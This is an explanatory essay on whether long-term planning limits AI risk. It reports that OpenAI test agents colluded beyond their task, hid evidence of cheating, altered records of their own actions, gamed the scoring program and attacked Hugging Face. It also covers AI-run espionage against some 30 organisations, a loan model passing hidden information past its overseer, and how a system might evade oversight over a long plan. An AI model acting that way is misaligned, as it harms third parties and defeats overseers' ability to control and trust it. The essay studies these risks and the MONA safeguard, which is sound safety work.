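In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation.

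People still did most of the high-level decomposition. They chose the targets, built the software that divided each operation into technical tasks, and decided when to go on to the next stage. They also had to check the results, because Claude's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or supposed secrets that were already public. The percentages are Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little for anyone else to verify them.

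A few human decisions can make up for a lot of unreliability. Suppose an operation has five stages of ten steps each, and an AI gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. Working alone, with no way to repair a mistake, it completes all 50 steps 8 per cent of the time. If a person notices whenever a stage fails and can restart each stage up to twice, the figure rises to 72 per cent.

An attacker with many targets can also tolerate failure. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of getting into each of 30 organisations has a 96 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Gary Marcus's objection that a 50 per cent success rate is too low for most businesses is therefore little reassurance about such attacks.

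### Harmful means in an assigned task

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI let three outside researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. The researchers published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

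OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in test software and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the benchmark included weaknesses that nobody could exploit in the intended way, so an agent given one of those tasks could pass only by cheating.

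About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody had given them the subgoals they adopted:

- share information and divide up the work
- find a general way to make the scoring program pass them
- hide the evidence of cheating, including by altering the records of their own actions
- find out how the scoring program worked
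- break into Hugging Face to look for clues about it

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand the scoring program, not to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. At least one judged it malicious and did not take part.

The agents were good at proposing subgoals and sharing them out. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point worked on something that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own score to get information for the group. Moonshot had to train its Kimi K2.5 orchestrator to delegate, but these agents divided the work among themselves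 during the test.

The agents were much worse at checking. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they had a universal cheat within four hours. They didn't trust it, because they believed the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never had such a check. The agents spent days trying to get around it and attacked a real company in the process.

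This is close to what Russell predicted with his coffee robot. Breaking into Hugging Face was useful for getting a passing score, and the agents could see that without any desire for power. It also fits Soares's argument about persistence, since one of the models was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The investigators' account gives no sign that the agents had an aim beyond the evaluation, so a harmful subgoal can come from a goal that ends within days.

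The investigators inferred motive from what the agents wrote. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to do much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small fraction of the activity.

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the group, but there were so many that at least one was likely to show rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a channel that others could join. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 3 per cent in a test of 300 agents and 95 per cent among 30,000. The average behaviour of agents in a small test therefore does not reliably predict what a very large group will do when one agent's discovery can spread to the rest.

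The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far a single model can get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed against a well-protected company. The result does suggest that the people in the espionage campaign could now leave more of the plan to the model.

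### AI systems that speed up AI research

The most detailed evidence on AI's contribution to AI research comes from a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

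METR's main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain too. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

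People still direct the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes a researcher who says that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Here the researcher proposes the ideas and judges the results, and Claude does most of the work in between. This can speed up research even if the model cannot plan a research programme.

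How much AI speeds up a company's work depends on how much of that work people still do without it. In informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and even if they were right, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. If AI did 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45 per cent unchanged, all the work together would take half as long. Even if AI did its 55 per cent instantly, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast. To go ten times as fast, it would have to cut the unassisted part to less than a tenth of the original work.

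Choosing what to work on is probably in that unassisted part, so decomposition could limit how far the acceleration goes. But the calculation assumes that the amount of each kind of work stays fixed, and a team that can easily try ten ideas has less need to pick the best one in advance.

There are good reasons to doubt the twofold estimate itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Toby Ord also gets about 1.4 by treating Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replies that the public test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

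Outsiders can't assess that reply, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He adds that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He says METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

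The estimate matters for a safety commitment by Anthropic, which has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its work enough for it to make two years' worth of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to protect its models better against theft and to monitor its own AI development closely. In August 2026 it reported that it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that a later stock-market filing by Anthropic says it has now crossed it. People were still setting the direction of the company's research when it crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning.

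### A long plan against opposition

Russell, Carlsmith and others warned mainly about a system that pursues its own ends while people try to stop it. Researchers have much less evidence about this danger than about the others. Neither METR's original suite nor the 32-step attack includes anyone working against the AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did try to hide what they were doing, but mainly from a scoring program, and their activity fell off within days as many of their runs ended.

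Opposition makes a long plan much harder. Suppose that overseers have a 2 per cent chance each day of discovering a system's plan, and that discovery ends it. A four-day plan then escapes discovery 92 per cent of the time, a month-long plan 55 per cent, and a year-long plan less than 0.1 per cent. To have an even chance of going undiscovered for a year, the system would have to keep the daily risk below about 0.2 per cent. A system caught trying to escape human control also may not get a second chance, whereas spies who fail against one target can try another.

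However, the overseers' chance of discovery may be lower for a system that has information about how they work. They may also notice something odd and misread it. A system that runs as many copies may survive the loss of one.

A system in this position would have to keep revising its plan as people changed their defences, often without knowing whether it had achieved a subgoal. It would also have to get money, computing power or human help without drawing attention. Today's agents are weakest in roughly these conditions, where nobody defines success and feedback comes late or not at all. The claim that decomposition is a bottleneck is most convincing for this danger, although evidence of the ability is missing partly because tests are lacking.

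The third danger could bring the fourth closer, because faster AI research could shorten the time before somebody trains a system that can make and defend such a plan.

### The case that the bottleneck holds

Naam's data from OpenAI and Google are the best evidence that agents can't yet manage long projects in ordinary work. Rough curves through OpenAI's success rates suggest that, if both trends continued, agents there would reach a 50 per cent success rate on eight-hour assignments in about nine months, but would need about seven years to reach 80 per cent. A long plan depends on many such assignments going right in a row, so the slower trend is arguably more important.

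In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues also found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks, checking whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes to a task and can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that such weaknesses limit what AI systems are allowed to do. Organisations are slow to adopt a technology where mistakes have serious consequences, and they want to see it work on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally, or kept pursuing a goal by unacceptable means, would probably do so early and not be given more important tasks.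 On this view, the power that people give to AI systems matters at least as much as the systems' abilities, and people can control how much power they give.

Cohen and colleagues would object that a capable system can behave well until it has real power. The Hugging Face incident suggests a simpler objection, that agents can do damage without being given power. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and they did their damage with access that nobody had meant to give them. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals does little about risks that arise inside AI companies, which run their newest models in large numbers before anyone else can use them. It also doesn't restrain a hacker who doesn't mind if most attempts fail.

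This view is therefore most convincing for an AI system that runs a project for months without help, but it is a weak reason to worry less about AI risk in general.

### The case that it is giving way

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, expects the remaining limits to fall quickly. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that METR's horizons are now doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.

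Such forecasts come from counting doublings. A 2,000-hour working year is 50 times as long as a 40-hour working week, or about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, agents that succeed at half of week-long tasks could succeed at half of year-long tasks in just under two years.

The argument also relies on better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within a year. In *AI 2027*, AI research doesn't reach a twofold speed-up until early 2027, so Rodriguez and thezvi both conclude that events may be several months ahead of the scenario. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will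 build superintelligence within a year.

The weak point in the argument is the inference from progress on clear tasks to progress on unclear ones. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. A model can get much better at such tasks while people still decide which of them are worth doing, as they do at OpenAI and Anthropic. METR also says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that it isn't confident in its conclusion about them.

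But the old limit may not last. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, rose from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in six months, so some kinds of goal-finding have clearly improved very fast. The evidence about the kind that requires judging what is worthwhile is thin and may already be going out of date. It includes METR's finding that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

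### The case that it was never the gate

Some harms do not depend on an AI system's ability to make long plans. Russell himself warned about social media algorithms that choose one post at a time and about weapons that need very little intelligence. The espionage campaign also fits, because people supplied most of the plan. For people working to prevent harm in the next year or two, asking whether AI systems can plan like a person may distract from more useful questions, such as who can use the models and what the models can access.

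This argument works well for misuse but less well for the Hugging Face incident, because the agents there did break a goal into subgoals, hundreds of them at once. GPT-4, which could handle METR's tasks only up to a few minutes long, would almost certainly have failed. This danger did depend on the ability, but it required days of planning rather than months, and agents could plan that far by July 2026.

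The harms also differ in size. The hackers got into a few organisations, and the agents attacked one company. An irreversible loss of control would be far worse, and it is much harder to see how that could happen without a system that plans well over a long period. So the largest danger may depend on the missing ability even if the nearest ones don't.

### Training agents without long plans

If the largest danger depends on the ability to find long plans, developers could try to train useful agents without that ability. Cohen and colleagues propose forbidding the most capable long-term planners. In a 2025 paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead propose changing the training, using a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

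In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that come later, so an agent can learn the first step of a plan that its overseers would reject if they understood it. MONA trains each action only on

Rₜ₊₁ + Aₜ

where Rₜ₊₁ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is the overseer's approval. The overseer rates how good the action looks for the long run, without waiting to see what comes of it. The agent therefore has foresight only to the extent that the overseer does.

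In one test, an agent in a small grid is supposed to push a single box into a hole. It gets a point for every box that goes in, but a camera ends the episode when it detects the first one. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push others into the hole. Suppose the intended plan earns 1 point and blocking the camera first earns 2. Ordinary training gives the blocking move credit for the 2 points that follow, so the agent learns it. Under MONA, the blocking move earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no good reason for it gives it a low rating. If the overseer rates it 0 and rates a push towards the hole 0.5, the agent learns to push towards the hole.

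Farquhar and colleagues also ran two tests with language models. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its measured reward rose while its programs got worse. In the other, a model that assessed loan applications learned to pass on applicant information it was not supposed to use, in a form that an overseer would miss. MONA prevented the exploit in all three settings without requiring the researchers to detect it.

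These tasks involved very few decisions or took place in a tiny grid, so we don't yet know whether the method works for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step when the immediate reward is wrong. Designers can make a step as long as they like, and longer steps leave more room for a bad plan. MONA doesn't protect against misuse either, because a hacker who oversees an agent will approve harmful steps.

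MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the best moves of the match. An overseer who shared the commentators' opinion would have trained the program not to play it. The same would happen to an unusual approach in medicine or engineering whose value becomes clear only at the end. Agents have learned much of their ability to do long tasks through reinforcement learning on whole tasks, and a company that uses MONA gives up part of that gain while its competitors may not.
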